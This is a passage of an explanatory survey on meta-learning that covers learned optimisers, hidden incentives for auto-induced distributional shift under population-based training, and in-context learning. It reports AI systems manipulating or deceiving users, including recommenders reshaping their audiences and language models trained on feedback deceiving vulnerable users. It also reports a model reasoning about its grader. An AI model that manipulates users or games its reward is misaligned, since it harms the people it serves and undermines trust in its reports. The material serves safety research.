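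The researchers then studied how the memory changes near the state it settles into once training has converged. There it behaves almost like a linear system, and each of the system's eigenvalues gives the decay rate of one running average of past gradients. On one test problem, a single average accounted for most of the optimiser's behaviour, so the optimiser had essentially learned momentum. Some of the optimisers had learned the same decay rate that was best for hand-tuned momentum. The researchers also found that optimisers had learned learning-rate schedules and ways of adapting the rate to the gradients.

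These optimisers had only the gradient as input, and each was trained for one small problem. Metz and colleagues list the same kind of analysis for VeLO as an open question. Oh and colleagues found that some of the DiscoRL predictions with no assigned meaning forecast large rewards and how random the agent's policy will soon be. This explains part of what the agents learn to predict, but not how the meta-network turns those predictions into targets.

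Restricting the form of a learned rule makes it easier to check. The gradient-history optimiser can move a group of parameters only along a weighted average of its past gradients, so a reader can see from the weights how much each past period contributed to a step. The network that chooses the weights is still hard to interpret.

### Behaviour beyond the training horizon

Several experiments have shown that learned rules can fail outside the conditions they were trained in. VeLO was trained on runs of at most 200,000 steps. When training a model that predicts the properties of materials, it did far better than a tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than the baseline and worse than in its own shorter runs.

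VeLO also worked poorly for continuing a finished run, as developers do whenever they fine-tune a model. Metz and colleagues tried four ways of continuing on 620 tasks. Carrying on from the final state gave the worst result in 52% of cases, and restarting the optimiser often made the loss jump. When VeLO trained a simulated four-legged robot with gradients from evolution strategies, the robot learned only to stand still.

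All these failures are easy to detect, because the loss rises or the robot does not walk. A change in the model's behaviour that leaves the loss low would be more worrying, but none of these experiments tested for one.

Because VeLO depends on the planned length of a run, the loss can fall sharply just before the planned end, as it did in several tests. A developer who tests a half-trained model for dangerous abilities and expects steady progress from there could therefore underestimate the finished model. This assumes that dangerous abilities would appear as late as the fall in the loss, which is a guess. Hand-designed schedules that lower the learning rate at the end have a similar effect, but developers know about it in advance because they wrote the schedule.

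### What a learned rule might teach

An update rule affects both how fast a network trains and which solution it reaches. On ImageNet, Rezk and colleagues found that VeLO had more than twice the training loss of the best hand-designed optimiser but the lowest validation loss of all the optimisers tested. Huang and colleagues' learned optimisers instead overfitted with the data augmentation that suited AdamW, and needed stronger augmentation to reach their best accuracy. With VeLO, the internal activations of large language models grew until training diverged, and Metz and colleagues had to add a penalty on large weights.

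Hand-designed optimisers have such biases too. In the same ImageNet test, Adam reached a much lower training loss than gradient descent with momentum but a higher validation loss. But researchers have had years to study Adam's biases, while those of each new learned rule are unknown. A bias in a widely used rule would also affect every model trained with it.

Such a bias could affect a model's goals or honesty, though this is conjecture. The argument is that the outer loss measures only prediction error or reward. If two rules score equally well but one tends to produce models that behave badly in untested situations, the outer loop would not select against it. None of the studies described here measured this, and most of their learners were far too small for the question to make sense. Researchers could test it by training the same language model to the same loss with AdamW and with a learned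 optimiser, then comparing how the two resulting models behave in safety evaluations.

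## How an outer loop can reveal hidden incentives

A model whose outputs affect its future data can improve its score either by learning the task better or by changing the data. Suppose a news site trains a recommender to predict which articles its visitors will click. The recommender can learn what visitors like, or it can drive away the visitors whose clicks are hard to predict. Both raise its accuracy, but the site's owners want only the first.

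Krueger and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce a learner that never uses the second way, and that adding an outer loop can lead the learner to use it even when the loss or reward stays the same. Their meta-learning experiments are all single-task, and most use population-based training (PBT).

### Auto-induced distributional shift

Supervised learning normally assumes that every data point comes from the same fixed distribution. A distributional shift is a change in that distribution. Krueger and colleagues call a shift auto-induced if the algorithm's outputs cause it. If a crash-prediction system is trained on summer data and is then used on snowy roads, the shift is not auto-induced, because winter would have come without the system.

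A recommender can cause two kinds of distributional shift. If its choices drive some users away, they change the distribution of inputs, P(x), which is called covariate shift. If its choices change what a given user clicks on, they change the distribution of right answers for a given input, P(y|x), which is called concept shift.

Such shifts can be good or bad. Engineers build collision alarms to cause one, since the driver brakes and avoids the predicted crash. A medical model that gave asthma patients a low risk score for pneumonia could have caused a harmful one. Their risk was low because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. Doctors who treated them less because of the score would have put them in danger.

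A neighbouring field studies performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses D(θ) for the distribution of data produced by deploying a model with parameters θ. Researchers in that field look for training methods whose models do well on the distribution they produce. By contrast, Krueger and colleagues want to know when a learner will exploit its influence on the data although its designers don't want it to.

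### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues define four terms for incentives, which the news recommender illustrates.

| An incentive is | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would improve performance | Some types of user are easier to predict than others |
| Hidden | The learner would not learn the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training | Each update uses only the current click and ignores who will visit tomorrow |
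| Revealed | With enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than by chance | An outer loop copies the recommenders that end up with predictable users |
| Pursued | The learner actually behaves this way | The recommender drives unpredictable users away |

Developers often hide incentives from learners. For example, a classifier would score better if it memorised the test set, so researchers keep the test set out of its training data. The incentive remains, but the classifier can't act on it.

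Hiding a learner's incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. A recommender whose incentive is hidden may still change someone's mind by showing a well-argued article, while one with an incentive to preserve preferences would have a reason to avoid that article. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive, because people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments.

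One way to hide incentives for auto-induced shift is to use a myopic learner, whose training signal rewards only immediate results. Changing the distribution of data can only improve later results, so the training signal never rewards it. But developers may depend on this protection without knowing it, and could then remove it with a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure.

It is also hard to tell from a learner's behaviour whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive by chance, or because the learner is too small or has trained too briefly. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals. A learner fails a test if it sacrifices immediate performance to make its later task easier.

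### The prediction test

In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub>, and its loss is the squared error. Both have a mean of 0, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for each. The variance of y<sub>2</sub> is always 1, and the variance of y<sub>1</sub> is normally σ² but drops to 0 if the learner's previous prediction for y<sub>2</sub> was above 0.5. The learner can therefore make the next y<sub>1</sub> perfectly predictable by making a slightly worse prediction for y<sub>2</sub>.

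Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an expected squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. If it predicts just over 0.5 for y<sub>2</sub>, its error on y<sub>2</sub> rises to about 1.25, but its error on y<sub>1</sub> is zero from the next step on, so the total falls to about 1.25.

Gradient descent does not find this strategy. The average slope of the current loss with respect to the prediction for y<sub>2</sub> is twice the prediction, so every step moves the prediction back towards 0. The reduction in loss on y<sub>1</sub> comes one step later, so it does not affect the gradient.

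### The prisoner's dilemma test

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the classic game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
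| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects therefore receives −1/2 per step, and an agent that always cooperates receives 0.

The names can be misleading, because the designers of this test want defection. Cooperation stands for giving up reward now for a more favourable environment later, as when a recommender gives up some clicks today to make its users more predictable tomorrow.

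The agent does not observe its previous action. Its policy is one number, θ, which sets the probability of defecting. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. With the discount factor set to 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent should learn to defect every time.

Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates now, and q the probability that it cooperated at the last step. Its average reward is then

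$$r = q - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When the inner loop computes an update, q is already in the past and only p can change. Lowering p raises the reward, so the inner loop pushes p towards 0.

### What PBT changed

Krueger and colleagues trained learners on both tests, with and without PBT. PBT's outer loop tuned the learning rate and copied parameters. It ranked learners by their loss or reward on the last step of each interval, a measure as short-term as the inner loop's.

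Learners passed both tests almost every time without an outer loop, but often failed with PBT and large populations. In the supervised test, predictions for y<sub>2</sub> rose, and in the prisoner's dilemma, many agents cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and agents cooperated more with larger populations and shorter intervals.

Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects. With a shorter interval, the outer loop intervenes more often, and the inner loop has fewer steps in between to push learners back towards defection. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which the outer loop can then copy. The starting values of θ come from a standard normal distribution, so the most cooperative of 10 learners typically starts by cooperating about 82% of the time, compared with about 96% for the most cooperative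 of 1,000.

This effect of the interval is consistent with short-horizon bias, in which frequent evaluation makes an outer loop more short-sighted. The benefit of cooperation arrives after one step, so even a very short evaluation can reflect it. If a behavior lowered performance at first and took hundreds of steps to help, the learner would rank low for many outer steps, and PBT with a short interval would probably replace it before the benefit arrived.

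### Why selection favours cooperation

One of the two mechanisms Krueger and colleagues suggest is that the outer loop optimises over a longer time. With an interval of 10, a learner's reward on the tenth step depends partly on what it did on the ninth, so an outer step can reward an action for its later effects.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because PBT also caused failures at an interval of 1. The other mechanism is a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it is in. A learner that is likely to cooperate now was probably also likely to cooperate a step ago. If its policy has hardly changed, q is roughly equal to p, and the average reward becomes

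$$r \approx p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The reward now rises with p instead of falling. The inner loop estimates how the reward would change if the agent acted differently in its current state. PBT instead compares different learners, each in a state that its own past actions produced, and the cooperative ones usually get higher rewards.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents, an interval of 1 and no inner loop. At first all the agents cooperate and receive a reward of 0. Then one agent, A1, starts defecting. After every step, PBT replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best, but the copy inherits the replaced agent's state. The table applies the reward rules step by step, with D for defect and C for cooperate. Ties go to the agent with the lower number, except that A1 is the best agent at step 1.

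| Step | A1 | A2 | A3 to A5 | Outer step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | C, 0 | A2 becomes a copy of A1 |
| 2 | D, −1/2 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | A1 becomes a copy of A2, which changes nothing |
| 3 | D, −1/2 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | A1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | C, −1 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | A1 becomes a copy of another cooperator, which changes nothing |
| 5 | C, 0 | D, −1/2 | C, 0 | A2 becomes a cooperator |
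| 6 | C, 0 | C, −1 | C, 0 | A2 becomes a copy of another cooperator, which changes nothing |
| 7 | C, 0 | C, 0 | C, 0 | |

An agent gains from defecting only in the first step after it switches. By step 3, both defectors' earlier defections are lowering their own rewards, and the outer loop replaces them one at a time. Krueger and colleagues describe only the first two steps and write that the cycle then repeats, but under their reward table the defectors disappear instead. The full calculation therefore strengthens their conclusion that cooperation can persist.

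The example explains how cooperation survives but not how it starts. If all five agents defect and one switches to cooperating, it receives −1 and PBT replaces it immediately. The outer loop needs some learners that already cooperate often, and the random starting policies provide them.

### Two controls

To separate the two mechanisms, Krueger and colleagues tested one algorithm with only the longer time scale and another with only the correlation.

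For the longer time scale, a second copy of REINFORCE replaced PBT as the outer loop. It adjusted the agent's parameters to maximise total reward over the last T steps, where T is the interval. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

The reward table explains why. For an agent that keeps the same policy throughout, a higher probability of cooperating costs 1/2 at each of the T steps and gains 1 at each of the T − 1 steps that follow a step in the same interval. The total reward therefore changes at a rate of

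$$(T-1) - \tfrac{1}{2}T = \tfrac{1}{2}T - 1$$

This is −1/2 for an interval of 1, so both loops push towards defection. It rises to 0 for an interval of 2 and to 4 for an interval of 10. With this outer loop, unlike PBT, a very short interval keeps the incentive hidden. Whether a shorter interval is safer therefore depends on how the outer loop assigns credit.

For the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the value of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of 0, each estimate was just the average reward that had followed the action. The agent chose at random on one step in ten.

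If both previous actions were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent tends to repeat its previous action, so each action's average reward depends mainly on the table entry for repeating it, which is −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.

Ten of 30 agents failed the test. In the failures that Krueger and colleagues plotted, the agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time, and they kept doing so when the runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The estimated values of cooperating and defecting both stayed at about −0.07. Given the reward table, this implied that the agents had cooperated on the previous step about 93% of the time when they cooperated, and 43% of the time when they defected.

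When the agent occasionally defects at random, it receives 1/2, which raises its estimate for defecting, so it switches to defecting. It then receives −1/2 repeatedly until that estimate falls again, and it goes back to cooperating.

However, these failures needed a special starting point. The first state was "cooperate", and the agent began with one artificial memory of receiving −1/2 for defecting. Without that kind of start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that correlation alone can sustain cooperation, but it is not evidence that Q-learning often fails this way.

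| Training | Optimises over more than one step | Exploits correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no outer loop | No | No | Passes |
| REINFORCE with a REINFORCE outer loop, T = 1 | No | No | Passes |
| REINFORCE with a REINFORCE outer loop, T > 1 | Yes | No | Can fail |
| Q-learning, no outer loop | No | Yes | Fails in 10 of 30 runs, from a special start |
| REINFORCE with PBT, T = 1 | No | Yes | Can fail |
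| REINFORCE with PBT, T > 1 | Yes | Yes | Can fail |

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step, in a fixed rotation. If a learner improves its environment, the next learner then gets the benefit.

In the formula for the average reward, q now depends on another learner's behaviour. A learner's own tendency to cooperate only lowers its reward, so PBT and the inner loop both favour defection. Suppose each of the five agents moves to the copy that the next-numbered agent has just left, and A5 moves to the one A1 left. Suppose also that A1 again switches to defecting and PBT overwrites A2 with A1. A5 then cooperates in the copy where A1 defected, receives −1 and becomes a defector. The same happens to A4 and then A3, and after six steps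 all five defect.

The method requires more learners than there are inner steps in an interval. With 100 learners and an interval of 10, each learner spends one step in each of 10 copies before the next outer step and never returns to a copy it has influenced. With 5 learners, each would visit every copy twice and could benefit from its own earlier influence. The copies must also not affect each other.

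Context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and it also worked for the two controls. No Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The main exception was PBT with 10 learners and an interval of 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time even though this setting satisfies the condition.

The condition would be very hard to meet at scale. PBT for reinforcement learning often uses intervals of a million steps or more, so applying it strictly would require over a million learners. A smaller population would delay each learner's return to a copy but not prevent it.

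### A simulated news recommender

The third experiment was closer to a real application. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each step works as follows:

1. The program draws a user at random. Types with higher loyalty are more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses which type of article to put at the top.
3. The user clicks on an article, according to the interests of that type of user.
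4. The recommender trains on the click, which it was trying to predict.
5. The loyalty of that type of user changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
6. The interest of that type of user in the top article rises a little.

The fifth step imitates self-selection, in which people return to sites that show them what they like. The sixth imitates the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. Loyalty changes ten times as fast as interests, and its effect compounds. If the site shows one type of user 100 articles that interest them as much as possible, the odds of drawing that type rise about twentyfold relative to a type whose loyalty has not changed.

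The experiment compared 20 ordinary learners with 20 learners under PBT, and repeated the comparison 20 times from matched random seeds. PBT had an interval of 10 and ranked recommenders by accuracy. It copied the parameters of successful ones but did not adjust any hyperparameters.

PBT recommenders became accurate sooner and reached higher accuracy. Under PBT, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more in total. A single type of user usually came to dominate the site within a few hundred steps. The simulation causes such shifts by design, so the relevant result is the additional shift under PBT.

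A better recommender might change its users more just because it is better at showing them what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared PBT and ordinary recommenders at equal accuracy. PBT recommenders changed their users less than ordinary ones did when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above that. The researchers concluded that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

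The causation could also run partly the other way. Clicks are easier to predict once one type of user dominates, so a large shift raises accuracy. This applies to both groups, but PBT recommenders still had a larger shift at the same high accuracy. PBT had evidently selected recommenders that got more of their accuracy from a changed audience.

The results held for other settings as long as the user types started out about equally common and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that when interests change quickly, a recommender has to keep relearning its task, which leaves the outer loop little chance to favour investing in the audience.

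Here, context swapping made ordinary recommenders learn less well and had no significant effect on how far or how fast users changed under PBT. The copies of the site start with the same users but soon differ, so good behaviour in one copy may be bad in another. Context swapping therefore works best when learners cannot change their environments much, but the hidden incentive also matters least in those cases.

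### Evidence outside the toy environments

All three environments are toys built to contain the incentive. The unit tests show that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive, but not how often this happens in practice. In a real system, the benefit might come too late or be too small for the outer loop to detect, or other incentives might outweigh it.

Real recommenders do have the feedback that the simulation assumes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) studied a short-video platform that sent users sleep reminders to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. The campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and the recommender learned from the new data to show more of it. This was a feedback loop between users and an algorithm, but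 nobody tested whether the algorithm had an incentive to create it.

In language models, manipulation can appear without an outer loop if the reward itself encourages it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive vulnerable users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The training signal directly rewarded manipulation, so the incentive was not hidden, and making the learner myopic would not have removed it.

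Hidden incentives matter more for systems whose designers have tried to rule out such influence. One safety proposal is an "oracle", a capable AI that only makes predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that common ways of scoring predictions give higher expected scores when the outcome is more certain, so an oracle has an incentive to make the world more predictable. Developers can exclude a prediction's effect on the world from the gradient, but PBT or economic competition could still favour oracles that happen to steer outcomes.

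*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later paper that shares an author with the 2020 paper, applies the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. A system is consequence-blind if it does not pursue incentives to influence its environment. The later paper examines the language model itself rather than the effect of adding an outer loop to its training.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to put an outer loop over a language model or a working recommender and check for hidden incentives. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues used PBT to train language models in 2026, but the answers to their reasoning problems do not affect which problems come next, so that incentive is absent. It would be present if a company trained several versions of a chatbot, gave each its own returning users, and regularly replaced the least popular versions with copies of the most popular.

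Companies already run weaker outer loops when engineers compare versions of a product and keep the one with the best results. These loops have few versions and few outer steps. In the unit tests, small populations and long intervals mostly kept the incentive hidden, so the effect is probably weak in companies too, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Habits or planning

Another objection is that the outer loop copies learners that did well in the past, so it may spread habits that used to earn reward rather than create a learner that works out how to maximise future reward. For instance, a recommender might keep showing inflammatory articles because earlier versions gained a predictable audience that way. It would not need a model of its audience to do this, and it might continue after the habit had stopped being useful.

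The counterargument is that planning adapts faster, because a learner that can predict the effects of its actions can change its behaviour as soon as conditions change, while a learner with fixed habits has to lose reward first. A strong outer loop would then favour planning, but only if the learner's predictions are accurate enough and no simple habit does equally well with the same amount of computation.

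Krueger and colleagues' experiments cannot settle this. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma consists of a single probability, so it cannot plan, and its cooperation can only be a habit. The experiments therefore show that a learner can behave non-myopically without representing the future. The harm to a user of the news site could be the same either way, but testers would find a habit more easily because it appears in situations like those in training, whereas a planner could find new ways to influence people.

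*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model of ordinary reinforcement learning to compare reward-seeking, which plans by reasoning about reward, with habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In this model, reward-seeking is more likely to dominate when training is more varied. With enough variety, it can dominate even if it is very rare at first, and the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. If the same holds for outer loops, single-task meta-learning would tend to spread habits, and multi-task meta-learning would be more likely to favour planning.

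Some evidence comes from a large model, OpenAI's o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3 reasoned more and more about its grader over a reinforcement-learning run focused on capabilities. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites this work and hypothesizes that reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, because tracking what the grader rewards earns a high score under almost any reward function. The o3 run had no outer loop of the kind discussed here, but the result suggests that selection by reward can produce more than a collection of fixed habits in a model that can reason about its grader.

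### Where the fault lies

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger regards non-myopic behaviour under PBT as a failure of outer alignment, meaning that people set the wrong objective, because PBT explicitly rewards performance across training episodes. If ordinary training without PBT produced a non-myopic learner, Hubinger would regard that as a failure of inner alignment, in which a model acquires a different objective from the one it was trained on. Hubinger considers this second failure quite plausible too, because learners whose objectives extend beyond the current episode may be simpler or easier for training to find.

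An earlier version of the work, presented at a 2019 workshop, fits this reading. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, described online training with meta-learning as creating the incentive, and its title attributes the problem to the meta-objective.

But the outer loop's written objective in the prisoner's dilemma was the reward on a single step, the same quantity that the inner loop maximised. The long-term incentive arose because learners kept their parameters and environments from one outer step to the next, so a reviewer who read only the two formulas would have missed it.

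The 2020 paper therefore treats a performance measure as an incomplete specification. The measure defines the end that people want, and the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means. On this view, developers who add an outer loop change the specification even if they leave every loss and reward unchanged.

The two accounts lead to similar precautions. To find out what an outer loop rewards, a developer has to check how a learner's score is calculated and which past actions can affect it. In the prisoner's dilemma, resetting the environment before each evaluation would remove the benefit of earlier investments. But a company cannot reset its users, so a recommender would need another protection, such as scoring each version on a fresh group of users that no version has influenced.

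## Learning processes that arise inside a trained network

In MAML, a programmer writes the inner loop, and the outer loop chooses only its initial weights. A network with memory does not need a hand-written inner loop. Training over many tasks can produce a network whose activations change with experience in a way that amounts to learning, while its weights stay fixed.

### Recurrent networks that learn with frozen weights

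In 2016, *RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*, by Yan Duan and colleagues, and *Learning to reinforcement learn*, by Jane Wang and colleagues, showed this for reinforcement learning with nearly the same idea. Both used a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from one time step to the next. At each step, the network also receives its previous action and the reward that followed. The hidden state is cleared when a new task begins, but RL² keeps it across all the episodes of one task.

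The outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning on the weights φ. The inner loop is the change in the hidden state, and one inner step is one time step. A learner's lifetime is the time it spends on one task, and the horizon is the same length because the outer loop optimizes the total reward over that whole period.

Hoppmann and Scholz call RL² the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners. They add that these methods do not explicitly divide learning into a meta-level and a task level, so the two loops are an interpretation of what the trained network does.

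### A two-armed bandit, pull by pull

A bandit is a set of slot machines, or arms, with unknown chances of paying out. Suppose that in every task one of two arms pays 1 on 80% of pulls, the other pays 1 on 20%, and the program decides at random which is which. The network gets ten pulls. A single number h in the hidden state is enough to play well:

$$h \leftarrow h + a\,(2r - 1)$$

Here a is +1 for the left arm and −1 for the right, and r is the reward, 0 or 1. A win on the left or a loss on the right raises h by one, and the other two outcomes lower it by one. The network pulls left if h is positive, right if it is negative, and either arm if it is zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the left arm is better is 4<sup>h</sup>/(1 + 4<sup>h</sup>).

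| Pull | Arm | Reward | h afterwards | Probability that left is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | Left | 0 | −1 | 20% |
| 2 | Right | 1 | −2 | 5.9% |
| 3 | Right | 0 | −1 | 20% |
| 4 | Right | 1 | −2 | 5.9% |
| 5 | Right | 1 | −3 | 1.5% |

No weight has changed, but the network now plays differently than it did at the start. Over ten pulls, a network following this rule wins 7.2 times on average, compared with 5 for a network that always pulls the same arm. The outer loop therefore favours weights that make the network keep such a count.

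The outer loop produces a learner only because the task varies. If the left arm were the better one in every task, a network that always pulled left would win 8 times out of 10, and learning within each task would not raise its score. That network would win only 2 times out of 10 if somebody swapped the arms.

Both arms are equally informative in this example, so the network never has to give up reward to gain information. Wang and colleagues also built a bandit that requires this tradeoff. One of ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh arm never paid more than 1, but the size of its payment revealed which arm paid 5. Over five pulls, the trained network chose the eleventh arm first and then went straight to the best one. The outer loop rewarded total return, which trained the inner learner to accept a low immediate reward for a later gain. This incentive is explicit in the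 outer loss, unlike the one that population-based training (PBT) can reveal to a myopic learner.

A trained network's hidden state is rarely as simple as a single count, but researchers can check what it contains. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network to choose between two or three snacks. Each look at a snack returned a noisy estimate of its value and slightly reduced the reward. With its weights frozen, the network tended to look at the snack it had examined least, and when there were three snacks, it soon stopped looking at the worst one.

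An ideal Bayesian observer would track each snack's estimated value and the precision of that estimate. Chen and colleagues read both from the network's hidden state with near-perfect accuracy, using linear decoders. The hidden state also changed by smaller amounts as evidence accumulated, as a Bayesian estimate does. Decoding shows that the hidden state contains this information but not that the network uses it, although the network's choices are consistent with it doing so.

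### In-context learning as an inner loop

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps activations for all the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than a hidden state of this kind. Its attention layers combine these activations. Each layer computes a key and a value for each earlier token and a query for the current token. It then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query.

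Tom Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) and described its training in terms of meta-learning. The outer loop was gradient descent during pretraining. They called the inner loop, in which the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, "in-context learning". The pretraining text contains many different small tasks, such as continuing a list of translations, but nobody labelled them as tasks.

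Johannes von Oswald and colleagues found out what the inner loop computes in a very simple case. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), they gave small transformers pairs of inputs and outputs, (x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>), from a random linear function and asked for the output at a new input x<sub>q</sub>. Suppose a learner solved this by gradient descent on a weight vector w, starting at zero, with the loss ½Σ(w·x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)². The gradient at zero is −Σy<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, so one step with learning rate η gives w = ηΣy<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, and the prediction is

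$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

An attention layer without its usual normalisation can compute exactly this sum, with x<sub>i</sub> as the keys, y<sub>i</sub> as the values and x<sub>q</sub> as the query. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1 and predicts 3. Attention computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 3. A second layer can carry out a second step, which moves w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, closer to the right answer of 6.

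A transformer can do this, but training won't necessarily produce one that does. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained one-layer models and compared them with the hand-built version. The two made nearly identical predictions. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also corrects for curvature.

### Limits of the gradient-descent account

The match between in-context learning and gradient descent holds for linear or nearly linear attention trained only on regression problems. Large language models differ in both architecture and training data. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but language models are sensitive to order. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues tested whether pretrained transformers learn in context by gradient descent, comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B,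 a language model with seven billion parameters. The two methods responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's predictions in different ways.

Much of what looks like learning from a prompt may also be recognition of a familiar task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and accuracy on many classification tasks hardly fell. The models must have used the examples more to identify the task and its format than to learn how to do it. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) then reversed the labels, so that positive film reviews were marked negative. The reversal had little effect on most small models' answers, but large models often followed it. Large models can therefore pick up a new rule from a prompt, although these results don't show how they do it.

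### How many tasks it takes

Recognition and general learning can look the same on familiar tasks. A network trained only on linear functions with a slope of 1 or 3 could use the examples to recognize which of the two slopes applies, or to estimate the slope from scratch. Given a new function with a slope of 5, a network that relies on recognition would settle on 3, the nearest slope from training, while a general learner would find 5.

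In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) measured how many functions a transformer must be trained on before it can estimate new ones rather than just recall those it has seen. They trained transformers on between two and about a million linear functions of eight variables, with the same total amount of training. With few functions, the models behaved like the ideal recaller. Above roughly 16,000 functions, they behaved like ridge regression, a standard method for estimating any linear function, and handled new functions about as well as old ones.

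Above the threshold, there were too many functions to store, and gradient descent found the general learner. This was not the best solution to the outer problem, because the outer loop drew only the training functions, and recall would still have given a lower loss on those.

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), by Louis Kirsch and colleagues, reports a similar shift in image classification. The researchers made new tasks from handwritten digits by mixing the pixels with random matrices and shuffling the labels. As the number of tasks grew, the networks went from memorising to learning, and could then learn from other image collections too. The size of a network's memory predicted this ability better than its number of parameters did, which makes sense if the inner learner keeps its state there.

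The inner learner can weaken as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained transformers on data that they could fit either by in-context learning or by storing the answers in their weights. In-context learning appeared first and then often faded, while the training loss kept falling.

### Agents that learn across attempts

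van Duijn and colleagues observe that research on language models long concentrated on learning during training, and that learning while a model is in use now has a growing role. An agent that fails at a task can keep its notes and try again. Standard reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so it gives the agent no reason to use an early attempt for finding things out.

Yulun Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the RL² arrangement to this problem in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. Their method, LaMer, gives a language model several attempts at the same task and credits earlier attempts with the rewards of later ones. Between attempts, the model writes a reflection on what happened, which stays in its context and serves the same purpose as the hidden state in RL². LaMer improved success over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the puzzle game Sokoban,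 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site.

The same idea works within a single answer. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), Yuxiao Qu and colleagues divided a model's written reasoning into stretches and rewarded each for how much it raised the chance of a correct final answer. On mathematics problems, this training produced two to three times the gain of rewarding only the final answer, and the models used their tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Fahim Tajwar and colleagues trained models on interactions from a range of text games, and the models then explored better in games they had not trained on.

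Unlike a bandit network, these agents keep a written record of their inner learning, in reflections that a person can read. But any information the model uses from them still passes through activations that nobody wrote.

### Mesa-optimisers

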